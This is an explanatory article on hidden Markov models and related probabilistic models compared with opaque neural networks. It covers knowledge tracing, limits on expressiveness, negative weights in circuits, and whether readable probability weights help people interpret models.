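Zhang and colleagues also used Monarch matrices in probabilistic circuits for images. On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, their circuit needed 4.62 bits for each colour value. This improved on the 5.08 bits of an earlier circuit, but three opaque networks did better still, needing between 3.72 and 4.28. Zhang and colleagues suggest that circuits lag further behind on images than on text because nobody has found a simple, repeating structure that suits images as well as the HMM suits text.

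### Predicting students' answers

In one field, an HMM with a handful of probabilities has come close to a deep network. Tutoring software needs to estimate which skills a student has mastered, and the standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses a separate HMM for each skill. The latent state is whether the student has mastered the skill, and the observation is whether the student answers an exercise correctly. The classic model has four probabilities:

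- the chance that the student had mastered the skill before the first exercise
- the chance of learning it between one exercise and the next
- the chance of guessing the right answer without having mastered it
- the chance of a slip, a wrong answer despite mastery

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which uses one LSTM for all the skills. They reported a large improvement over the classic model. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer investigated where the improvement came from in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (2016). For 50 skills, the deep network has about 250,000 weights, compared with 200 probabilities in the classic model.

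Khajah and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On exercises from Assistments, a mathematics tutor for schools, Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 for the deep network and 0.67 for the classic model. Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 from the classic model on the same data. They suspect that the earlier comparison averaged the classic model's AUC over skills but calculated the deep network's from all answers pooled together, which gives higher values. If so, the difference in evaluation would account for about a third of the reported advantage.

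Adding one more probability, the chance of forgetting, closed about half of the accuracy gap. In the classic model, a student who masters a skill never loses it. Suppose a student has a 0.5 chance of having mastered a skill at the start, a 0.1 chance of learning it after each exercise, a 0.2 chance of guessing right and a 0.1 chance of slipping. The student gets five exercises right and then three wrong. The classic model still predicts an 83% chance of a right answer on the next exercise, because it treats the three errors as probable slips. With a 0.1 chance of forgetting after each exercise, the prediction falls to 29%. On the Assistments data, adding this probability raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.83.

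Khajah and colleagues tried two other extensions. One groups exercises that seem to need the same skill, and the other gives more able students a lower chance of slipping and a higher chance of guessing right. They compared the model with all three extensions with the deep network on four data sets:

| AUC | Extended model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (Assistments) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
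| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Engineering course | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish course | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the two did equally well. The differences of 0.01 mean little, because each came from a single split into training and test data. Different extensions mattered for different data sets. Modelling forgetting didn't help with the simulated students, who never forgot systematically, but grouping the exercises was essential, because those data didn't include the skills. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that they had to analyse each weakness of the classic model and design a remedy for it, while the deep network needed no such analysis.

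Later work suggests that the result depends on the amount of data. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues compared deep networks, HMMs and logistic models in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* The logistic models predict each answer from a weighted sum of facts about the student's record. According to *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (2025), they were the most accurate on small data sets, and the deep network was the most accurate on large ones.

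Researchers still disagree about the size of the gap. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that modelling forgetting narrows it on several data sets. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) calls the deep networks' gain in accuracy substantial, though it adds that tutoring systems still use the classic method. Opaque networks have also continued to improve. *Principled Transformers for Predictive Performance in Knowledge Tracing* (Neubauer, Rudolph and Brefeld, 2026) presents a transformer designed purely for accuracy, which set new records on standard tests against 22 other models on eight data sets.

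Badrinath and Pardos combined the two approaches in *Optimizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with Neural Network Parameter Generation* (2025). In their model, a transformer computes the probabilities of learning, guessing and slipping, which can change over time. They report better predictions than both the classic model and deep networks. A teacher can still read the outputs as estimates of mastery but, as with other input-dependent tables, the reasons for a particular probability are hidden inside the transformer.

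### When the cost is large

The loss of accuracy seems to depend mainly on how much information about the past a model has to store. In data generated by an HMM, the belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the next observation, so a model with enough states loses accuracy only through imperfect training. A student's next answer depends largely on a few things that a designer can name, such as whether the student has learned the skill and how long ago. The next word of an article can depend on any of the names, events and grammatical constructions before it, and even half a million states left a large gap in accuracy.

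A designer who doesn't know which case applies can train an opaque network on the same data and compare the two models' accuracy. Khajah and colleagues argue that one can judge a model's assumptions only by testing it against a model with different ones. A large gap may mean that the structured model lacks something as simple as a probability of forgetting. But as Belief Net's results with 64 and 128 states show, it may also mean that an adequate structure was poorly trained.

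## Why do probabilities limit what a model can express?

Better training can't close every gap between an HMM and an opaque network. An HMM with a given number of latent states can carry only a limited amount of information from the past to the future. Its weights also can't be negative, so it needs more states for some sequences than it would if negative weights were allowed. Both limits follow from arguments short enough to check by hand.

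### How much of the past a latent state can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question, and picking out one of k equally likely alternatives takes log₂ k bits. The mutual information between past and future is the number of bits that past observations reveal, on average, about future ones. In an HMM with k states, it is at most log₂ k:

1. The past affects the future only through the present state. Anyone who knows that state learns nothing more about the future from the past observations.
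2. The past observations therefore can't reveal more about the future than the state itself would.
3. The state is one of k alternatives, so it can't reveal more than log₂ k bits about anything.

Chiu and Rush's HMM has 32,768 states, so it can carry at most 15 bits from the words so far to the words to come. Identifying one word in a vocabulary of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so the model can't pass on the identities of two words picked at random. Zhang and colleagues use 524,288 states, which raises the limit to 19 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of a full transition table.

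This limit holds even though the belief state is a list of real numbers and can take infinitely many values, because an HMM's forecast is always a weighted average of k fixed forecasts, one for each state. The belief state only supplies the weights. In the patient model, next month's test has a 0.84 chance of being normal if the patient is stable now and a 0.42 chance if the patient is declining. Raising the belief in "stable" from 0.44 to 0.45 moves the forecast from 0.605 to 0.609, so later tests give almost no information about which of the two beliefs the earlier tests had produced. The first test in this model gives 0.034 bits of information about the second, well below the limit of one bit.

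Storing the belief state exactly can still take much more than log₂ k bits of computer memory. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) points out that for some distributions, the memory needed to predict perfectly grows exponentially with the mutual information.

The limit also means that an HMM's distant past matters little on average. Suppose one reader has followed a text from the 32,768-state HMM since the beginning, and another opens it in the middle. Both know the model's tables and predict each word from what they have read. The second reader's total expected extra loss equals the information that the earlier text gives about the words that follow, which is at most 15 bits. Over the first 150 words, that averages at most 0.1 bits per word. More generally, Sharan and colleagues prove that for an HMM with k states, a predictor that uses only the last log₂(k)/ε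 symbols has an average extra loss of at most ε bits, however slowly the influence of the starting state fades. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) shows that if the HMM's states occur in their long-run proportions, the same limit applies at each position, so after 150 words the expected extra loss on the next word is at most 0.1 bits.

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) proves that in typical HMMs, the mutual information between two single symbols also falls exponentially with the distance between them. The past and future of a sequence can share unlimited information only if the model has infinitely many latent states. *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (Dębowski, 2012) constructs such models, including some in which the information between neighbouring stretches of a sequence grows as a power of their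 length.

### Latent states with several parts

A designer can raise the limit without adding many probabilities by building each latent state from several variables, as in a factorial HMM. Ghahramani and Jordan give the example of a sequence model that has to represent 30 bits about its history. An ordinary HMM needs 2³⁰ states for this, about a billion, while a factorial HMM needs only 30 variables with two values each. If each variable has its own transition table with two free probabilities, the model has 60 transition probabilities instead of about 10¹⁸. The tables can also remain readable, since one could describe the disease and another whether the patient takes the medicine.

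The log₂ k rule still holds, because 30 two-valued variables have 2³⁰ combinations. The factorial HMM needs fewer probabilities, but finding its exact belief state takes a lot of computation. For example, an abnormal test could come from the disease or from missed medicine, and learning that one occurred can make the other less likely, as in a noisy-OR network. The beliefs about the variables then depend on each other, so in general the exact belief state needs a number for every combination. Bittar and Garner's recurrent units avoid this by assuming their features are independent.

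### When a negative weight saves a state

An HMM's probabilities for two successive symbols form a table, which the HMM builds by multiplying two other tables:

P(first symbol, second symbol) = Σₛ P(first symbol and state s) × P(second symbol | state s at the first step)

For a patient with a normal test followed by an abnormal one, the sum is 0.72 × 0.16 + 0.06 × 0.58 = 0.150. The sum has one term for each of the k latent states, so the matrix product has inner dimension k. Every number in the sum is a probability, so none is negative.

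If the numbers could be negative, the smallest inner size that reproduces a table would be the table's rank. Without negative numbers, the smallest inner size is the table's non-negative rank, which can be larger. The two are always equal for tables of rank one or two, but they can differ at rank three. Consider a sequence of the symbols a, b, c and d with these probabilities for the first two:

| First symbol | Then a | Then b | Then c | Then d |
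|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The rank is 3. The rows for a, b and c are independent: of these three, only b's row has anything in the third column and only c's row has anything in the fourth, so none of them is a combination of the other two. The last row does depend on the others:

row d = row b + row c − row a

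A model with signed weights can therefore store three rows and produce the fourth with the weights −1, 1 and 1. For d followed by a, it computes (−1 + 1 + 0)/8 = 0, which is correct.

An HMM needs four states. Each state adds its own contribution to the table, and no contribution can be negative. Where the table has a zero, every state must therefore contribute zero. Now take the pairs aa, bc, cb and dd, each of which has probability 1/8. If one state contributed to both aa and bc, it could occur with a first symbol of a and lead to a second symbol of c. It would then contribute to ac, which has probability zero. Every other combination fails in the same way:

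| Two pairs that share a state | Pair that would wrongly become possible |
|---|---|
| aa and bc | ac |
| aa and cb | ca |
| aa and dd | ad |
| bc and cb | bb |
| bc and dd | bd |
| cb and dd | db |

So each of the four pairs needs its own state, and three states are too few. Four are enough if each state always emits its own symbol, is the starting state with probability 1/4, and moves to each of the two permitted next states with probability 1/2.

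If the sequence continues by the same rules, the signed model still needs only three dimensions, because the chance of any continuation after d is its chance after b, plus its chance after c, minus its chance after a.

### Gaps that grow without limit

The difference between three and four is small, but *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (Glasser, Sweke and colleagues, 2019) shows that such gaps can grow without limit. The models in the paper multiply a chain of small tables, one for each symbol. An HMM is a chain without negative entries. A Born machine, named after a rule in quantum mechanics, allows negative entries and squares the final result so that no probability is negative.

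In one example, a sequence contains two whole numbers, i and j, each from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1 and written in N binary digits. The probability of the sequence is proportional to (i − j)².

A signed model that doesn't square its output needs an inner size of 3, because (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j² has three terms. It can read i one binary digit at a time, keeping the values of 1, i and i². When a digit adds 2ⁿ to i, the new square is i² + 2·2ⁿ·i + 4ⁿ, a weighted sum of the three previous values. A Born machine needs an inner size of only 2, because it computes i − j and then squares the result.

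An HMM needs at least N states. For each number i, list the states in which the HMM could be after producing i. Two different numbers i and j can't have the same list. Since i followed by j has a positive probability, some state on i's list can go on to produce j. That state can't be on j's list, because j followed by j has probability zero. The 2ᴺ numbers therefore need 2ᴺ different lists, and k states allow at most 2ᵏ. For 20 binary digits (N = 10), the signed model needs 3 dimensions, the Born machine 2, and the HMM at least 10 states.

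HMMs are more compact than Born machines for some other sequences. Suppose a sequence encodes two numbers, i and j, with N binary digits each, and its probability is proportional to i + j. A chain without negative entries needs an inner size of 2, and Glasser and colleagues show how to convert it to an HMM with at most four states. A Born machine has to produce a square root of i + j for every pair before it squares the result. The square roots of different primes are not rational multiples of one another, and with real weights the inner size must be at least the number of primes up to 2ᴺ⁺¹. For sequences of 20 binary digits, that is about 300. Glasser and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that HMMs can also have an unlimited advantage over Born machines with complex weights.

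These theorems allow different tables at every step and require the model to reproduce the probabilities exactly. De las Cuevas, Klingler and Netzer (2020), in *Approximate tensor decompositions*, prove that many such gaps disappear if the model may make a fixed error, for example in the square root of the sum of squared errors. But for long sequences, that error can be tiny even when the model is badly wrong. If a million sequences are equally likely, replacing all their probabilities with zero gives an error of only 0.001. The sum of the absolute errors would be 1, but for that measure, their limit on the size of the approximate model grows with the number of possible sequences. *Border Ranks of Positive and Invariant Tensor Decompositions* (2023) adds that, for a fixed problem size, the gaps return once the permitted error is small enough.

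There is some evidence that the difference matters for real data. Glasser and colleagues fitted chains of equal inner size to six data sets, including Swiss family histories and votes in the US Congress. On all six, Born machines fitted better than chains without negative entries, which did about as well as HMMs trained with Baum-Welch. The comparison measured fit to the training data, so it supports the claim about what the models can express but doesn't show that Born machines predict new data better.

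The signed model without the square is always at least as compact as an HMM and can be far smaller than a Born machine, but it is hard to keep its outputs non-negative during training. Spectral learning can also produce negative probabilities.

### Circuits with negative weights

Probabilistic circuits may also need to be larger because they avoid negative numbers. *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) recounts that Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that a single subtraction can make a circuit exponentially smaller. But with unrestricted negative weights, even checking that a circuit represents a valid distribution is NP-hard, which makes learning the weights practically infeasible.

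In 2024 Lorenzo Loconte and colleagues proposed squaring the circuit's output and dividing by the sum of the squares over all possible inputs. The result is a valid distribution even when weights are negative. Computing the sum efficiently requires structured decomposability, which means that any two product nodes with the same scope split their variables in the same way. Squaring such a circuit gives another circuit, at most about the square of the original size.

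Suppose the two test leaves of the patient model, (0.9, 0.1) for "stable" and (0.3, 0.7) for "declining", have weights 1 and −3. The weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for a normal test and 0.1 − 2.1 = −2 for an abnormal one. The squares are 0 and 4, and dividing them by their total gives an abnormal test a probability of 1. An ordinary mixture of the two leaves can give it a probability of at most 0.7.

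Multiplying out the squares shows where this result comes from:

| | Normal test | Abnormal test |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the "stable" term | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Square of the "declining" term | 0.81 | 4.41 |
| Twice the product of the two terms | −1.62 | −0.42 |
| Total | 0 | 4 |

Without the third row, this would be an ordinary mixture. The "stable" row sums to 0.82 and the "declining" row to 5.22, so the probabilities of the two conditions would be 0.14 and 0.86. The third row is negative and belongs to neither condition. With it included, the model no longer samples a condition and then samples a test result from that condition. The weight of −3 isn't the probability of anything, and neither is its square.

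Loconte and colleagues proved that, for some distributions, squared circuits are exponentially smaller than ordinary ones with the same kind of structure. In *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) show that ordinary circuits can also be exponentially smaller than squares of real-valued circuits. Their proof uses a distribution in which each binary string's probability is proportional to one plus the number it represents, and it relies on the square roots of primes, as the i + j example does. Loconte, Stefan Mengel and Antonio Vergari proved a similar result at the same time.

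Both groups then combined the two designs by adding up several squares. In the version by Wang and Van den Broeck, the distribution is

P(v) ∝ Σᵤ |Σ_w f(v, u, w)|²

where v stands for the observed variables, u and w stand for hidden choices, and f is a circuit that may have negative or complex weights. Each u adds a non-negative amount, so a reader can still compute the probability of each value of u. The choices in w combine before the squaring, so they can cancel and have no such probabilities. With only one value of w, the model is an ordinary circuit, and with only one value of u, it is a squared one. Wang and Van den Broeck report that the combination can outperform both on tables of data and small images, even with the same computation time.

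Zuidberg Dos Martires generalises these designs by replacing each probability in a circuit with a positive semi-definite matrix, a square table that can have negative or complex entries but never produces a negative probability. For the two test leaves, the table has the squared weights 1 and 9 on its diagonal and −3 in the other two places. If every matrix is zero off the diagonal, the model is an ordinary probabilistic circuit. The off-diagonal entries provide the extra flexibility, but they have no meaning as probabilities.

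### From automata to recurrent networks

Researchers have also studied how many units a recurrent network needs to reproduce a model with explicit states. In *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, Svete and Cotterell compare recurrent networks with probabilistic automata, which emit a symbol with each move between states and can represent the same distributions as HMMs. An automaton is deterministic if its current state and the next symbol together determine its next state. They prove that recurrent networks whose units are either on or off can represent the same distributions as deterministic automata, and no others.

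To turn such an automaton into a network, they adapt a construction that Marvin Minsky published in 1954:

1. Create one unit for each pair of a state and the symbol that led to it. At any time, only the unit for the current pair is on.
2. From that unit, send a 1 to every pair that the automaton could reach in one move. From the next symbol, send a 1 to every pair that contains this symbol.
3. Let each unit add up what it receives, subtract 1, and switch on if the result is positive. Only the correct next pair receives both signals.
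4. Use the logarithms of the automaton's probabilities as the output weights, so that the softmax returns the probabilities themselves.

A reader who knew the construction could read the automaton from the network's weights, but Svete and Cotterell think trained networks are unlikely to learn it.

An automaton with 64 states and 128 symbols needs 8,192 units in this construction. An automaton without probabilities needs fewer, on the order of the number of symbols times the square root of the number of states. Probabilities can require more units because the network has to compute its logits as weighted sums of its units. Ten on-off units have 1,024 configurations, for example, but the logits for those configurations can't all be chosen independently. If the states have unrelated probabilities for the next symbol, the number of units must grow in proportion to the number of states. Svete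 and Cotterell also give automata for which it must grow in proportion to the number of symbols.

Some small automata generate sequences whose probabilities no network of on-off units can compute exactly. One example begins with an "a" and moves to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, each following symbol is "b" with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. Otherwise it is "c", which ends the sequence. After the "a", the probability of a "b" is 0.5. After one "b", it rises to 0.82, then to 0.890 and 0.899, approaching 0.9 without reaching it. Only one bit is hidden, which of the two states the automaton entered, but exact prediction requires infinitely many different values. A network with D on-off units has at most 2ᴰ configurations, so it cannot represent them all. The forward recursion handles this example because its activations can be any numbers between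 0 and 1.

Real-valued activations don't make recurrent networks more expressive than HMMs in every respect. *Comparing the modeling powers of RNN and HMM* (Salaün, Petetin and Desbouvries, 2019) compares the simplest continuous versions, which have one latent number, linear updates and normally distributed observations. In the HMM, the latent number changes at random, while in the recurrent network the previous number and observation determine it. The HMM can reproduce a covariance between observations that is 0.25 at one step apart and halves with each further step, but the recurrent network can't. If the covariance starts at −0.25 instead, only the recurrent network can reproduce it. The HMM fails in that case because its covariance at one step must have the same sign as the factor that multiplies it at each further step.

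## What does a reader learn from such weights?

A model can be small enough to print on half a page and still leave its reader unsure what to believe. Baucum and colleagues fitted two such models to the memory-test scores of 426 patients. Every number in the printed tables is a probability with a plain description, but two doctors who each read a different one of the models would draw different conclusions about the test and the patients.

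### Two accounts of one memory test

The patients took the Mini Mental Status Exam, which is scored from 0 to 30, once a year for three to five years. Baucum and colleagues counted the few scores below 17 as 17 and sorted the results into three bands: 27 to 30, 24 to 26, and 17 to 23. These bands correspond to the three latent states (no impairment, borderline, and mild).

One model is a standard HMM, trained with Baum-Welch on the scores alone. The other is their hidden Markov recurrent network with two small networks attached. The first, a single softmax layer, computes a patient's initial probabilities from age, gender, shrinkage of the temporal lobe and the level of amyloid-beta 42, a marker of Alzheimer's disease. The second, a single sigmoid unit, uses the probability that the patient is mildly impaired at each visit to predict the Clinical Dementia Rating, a separate assessment. Training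 minimises the losses for the two tests together.

| | Standard HMM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired patient is still unimpaired a year later | 0.898 | 0.970 |
| Borderline patient recovers within a year | 0.059 | 0.006 |
| Borderline patient becomes mildly impaired within a year | 0.311 | 0.327 |
| Unimpaired patient scores in the top band | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| Borderline patient scores in the borderline band | 0.819 | 0.548 |
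| Borderline patient scores in the top band | 0.175 | 0.449 |
| Mildly impaired patient scores in the lowest band | 0.836 | 0.687 |

The network predicted better than the HMM. In cross-validation, Baucum and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to a patient's final band, starting from the patient's first band. The average was 0.371 for the HMM and 0.413 for the network, and the network did better in all three bands. Neither figure is high, since giving every band a probability of one third would score 0.333.

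The models differ most in how they account for a change in score. Take a patient who scores in the top band one year and in the borderline band the next. The printed tables are enough to compute the chance of each explanation:

| | Standard HMM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired in both years, and the second score was too low | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Became impaired between the tests | 0.42 | 0.08 |
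| Already impaired in the first year, and the first score was too high | 0.24 | 0.58 |

These figures use the initial probabilities that Baucum and colleagues report, although the network's initial probabilities vary from patient to patient. Under both models, the patient is probably impaired now. If a doctor had started a treatment after the first test, the patient has quite likely become worse during the treatment under the HMM, but under the network the patient was probably impaired all along. In that case, the falling score is almost no evidence against the treatment.

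### Which account to trust

The network's better predictions are some evidence in its favour, but it had more information than the HMM: four additional facts about each patient and training data from a second test. This information could fully explain the better predictions, even if the network's estimate of the exam's accuracy is no closer to the truth than the HMM's. Baucum and colleagues report no run with only one of the two additions, so it is unclear which of them changed the estimate from 0.819 to 0.548. Such runs would be easy to interpret, because the network without either addition has the same likelihood as a standard HMM.

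The second test may also have changed what the states mean. Training adjusts the probability of mild impairment to predict the Clinical Dementia Rating. This shifts the "mild" state towards people whom that assessment would classify as having dementia, and away from people who merely score between 17 and 23. The figure of 0.687 would then partly measure how well two tests agree. If the boundary of "mild" moved, the boundary of "borderline" probably moved too, and 0.819 and 0.548 could both be correct for different groups of patients.

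The HMM's figures may also be unreliable. In the simulations by Baucum and colleagues, both training methods estimated the test's accuracy at about 0.8 whether its true accuracy was 0.6 or 0.9. The HMM's estimates for borderline and mild impairment, 0.819 and 0.836, are close to that value. The simulated sequences were much longer than five visits, so the comparison is loose, but it makes these two estimates weak evidence that the test is accurate.

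The names of the states can also mislead. Everyone in the study had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, yet the models start 73% and 67% of patients in the state "no impairment". The name comes from a range of scores, so a doctor who took it literally would conclude that most of the diagnoses were wrong.

Testing patients twice within a few weeks would help decide between the models, because the true state would hardly have time to change. Among patients who score in the borderline band the first time, the HMM implies that 69% would do so again, while the network implies 45%. Retesting is an imperfect check because both models assume that errors on different occasions are independent. A person with little schooling might score too low every time, and the two results would agree more often than the exam's accuracy justifies. A specialist's diagnosis, made without seeing the score, would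 avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to decide which diagnosis corresponds to "borderline".

Baucum and colleagues favour the network's account. They suggest that changes in score more often come from errors in the exam than from changes in the patient, and that the exam might be more useful with fewer categories. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but this study can't establish them.

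### From three states to 32,768

Baucum and colleagues gave each state a starting meaning by pairing it with a score band. Belief Net starts from random tables, so a reader has to work out afterwards what the states represent. Chen and colleagues tried to do this for the 64 states that Belief Net learned from the Federalist Papers. State 33 gives high probabilities to digits and capital letters, and state 18 only to capitals. Lowercase letters are generally likely across the states, perhaps because they make up most of the text. Each state has only a few likely next states.

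This roughly describes two of the 64 states. The finding is sensible, since capitals and digits do occur in different places from other characters, but most readers of English already know that. The description also covers only what the states emit. To learn whether state 18 marks the start of a sentence or the start of a name, a reader would have to look at which states lead to it, or run the forward recursion over the essays and see where the belief in state 18 is high. Most of the other states have no obvious label. Two states that both give lowercase letters high probability may differ in which letters are most likely, in what follows them, or in no way that a person would recognise.

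The tables for this model hold about 9,400 probabilities, which a determined reader could still look through. Chiu and Rush's HMM with 32,768 states has just over a billion transition probabilities, which would take 34 years to read at one per second without a break. Each number is as meaningful as the monthly risk of decline in the patient model, but nobody could take in more than a tiny sample. Lipton makes the same point about simple models in general, arguing that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a small neural network.

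### Simulating, understanding, querying and correcting

Weights that are probabilities provide what Lipton calls decomposability, because each part has a meaning. His other two kinds of transparency are simulatability, which means that a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time, and algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably reaches a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these distinctions to classify methods, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

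An HMM is simulatable only if it is small. In the two-state patient model, updating the belief state takes six multiplications and two divisions. With 64 states, it takes more than 4,000 multiplications for every character. Lipton observes that even a large decision tree can take little work per prediction, because each case follows a single path from the root to a leaf. An HMM update generally uses the entire transition table, unless the belief state rules out some states. An HMM is also not algorithmically transparent, because training from different starting points can produce different tables.

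Understanding part of a model often takes knowledge from outside it. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needs treatment would have endangered them. Transition probabilities can be misread in the same way. A low risk of decline may reflect a mild disease or an effective treatment, and the table doesn't show which.

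A user can query the model without reading its tables. The chances of the three explanations for the falling memory score came from an exact calculation, which a computer can also do with 32,768 states. The answer follows exactly from the model's probabilities, so it will be wrong if they are wrong, but the user doesn't have to wonder whether an approximate explanation has left something out.

A reader can also correct a probability by hand. Suppose a doctor became convinced, from a study in which patients took the exam twice, that the network's figures for borderline patients were right. She could copy that row (0.449, 0.548 and 0.003) into the standard HMM. For the patient whose score fell, the chance of having become impaired between the tests would drop at once from 0.42 to 0.27. An opaque network has no single weight for the exam's accuracy that she could replace. However, the HMM's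 transition table would still come from a fit that assumed a more accurate exam, so the HMM would count some exam errors as real changes in patients. The doctor would do better to keep the corrected row fixed and retrain everything else.

Corrections may also matter less than people expect. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), twelve people who said they could diagnose skin diseases from images worked with a model that let them change the concepts behind its diagnosis. Seven of them made 93 changes, and only 12 of these altered the model's prediction. They were correcting conclusions about single cases, whereas the doctor would be correcting a permanent weight, but in both situations a number can be easy to read and change but have little influence on the result. With an HMM, one can at least compute that influence in advance.

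### Experiments with readers

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The predictions for nearly all the apartments were the same in every version, so differences in behaviour came from what people could see.

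People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

Visible weights also made it harder to catch a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the difference disappeared. It came back in the last experiment, which dropped that step, but a warning that the apartment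 was unusual largely removed it.

The weights also helped the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much the model added for a bathroom. They note that such debugging would have been harder with a black box. Readable weights may therefore be more useful to someone looking for flaws in a model than to someone judging one case after another. The experiments used a single linear model and members of the public, so doctors with an HMM might behave differently.

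Later results are also mixed. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a readable model that adds up the effects of the inputs and shows each effect as a plot. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on too little data, so it predicted, for example, more rentals in strong wind. The participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. But they answered only about a third of the questions about where the model went wrong correctly, and guessing would have got a sixth right. All the participants saw the plots and knew that the model was imperfect, so common sense about bicycles could explain the improvement just as well as the plots.

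People can also predict a model's decisions without understanding how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict an AI's decisions about artificial time series from explanations of varying correctness. Even with fully correct explanations, only some of them did much better than chance. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

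In these studies, people knew what each input was, such as bathrooms or wind speed. With latent states, they first have to work out what each state represents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) measured how well people do this with topic models. Participants saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one improbable word, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. In a coherent topic, the added word is as obvious as "apple" in a list of animals. But when the topic's own words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven people in eight picked "taxis" instead of the added word. In another task, participants saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and had to pick the topic that the model had not assigned to the document.

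Chang and colleagues compared three topic models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. In all three, a topic is a list of word probabilities. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted new documents best, but people's answers agreed with it least. Across the models, a higher likelihood tended to go with less agreement. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. They also point out that the task may be a little unfair to the correlated model, because the odd word may come from a closely related topic and so be harder to spot. Even so, the result is a warning that adding latent states to an HMM to improve its predictions may make the states harder to name, even though the weights remain probabilities.

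### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She writes that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. A real explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. It may also reproduce the black box's predictions using different inputs from the ones the black box uses. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record could seem to depend on race, because all three are correlated in the data.

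Using probabilities as weights avoids this problem because the model computes with the same tables the reader sees. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) accepts that most applied Bayesian statistics could count as interpretable, since its models describe how the data arose. HMMs would qualify for the same reason. The paper also repeats Rudin's proposal that people should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives only if they have proved that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

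The proposal would sacrifice little accuracy if Rudin is right that accuracy and interpretability often don't conflict. She reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 facts about a person. When she worked on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Using models that people could read led to larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data.

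Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this should happen when outcomes are noisy. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts have to use simpler ones. It also leaves many different models about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. She accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language, where the input nearly determines the right answer. The comparisons of HMMs with opaque networks fit this division fairly well, since HMMs came close on students' noisy answers but fell far behind on text.

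Recent evidence weakens the claim about accuracy for tables of data, where Rudin's case should be strongest. A version of the opaque network in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 such datasets. The benchmark also includes the readable EBM, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). But the winning margin may be too small to matter in practice. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM beat XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on a different collection of data, although it still trailed the best opaque models.

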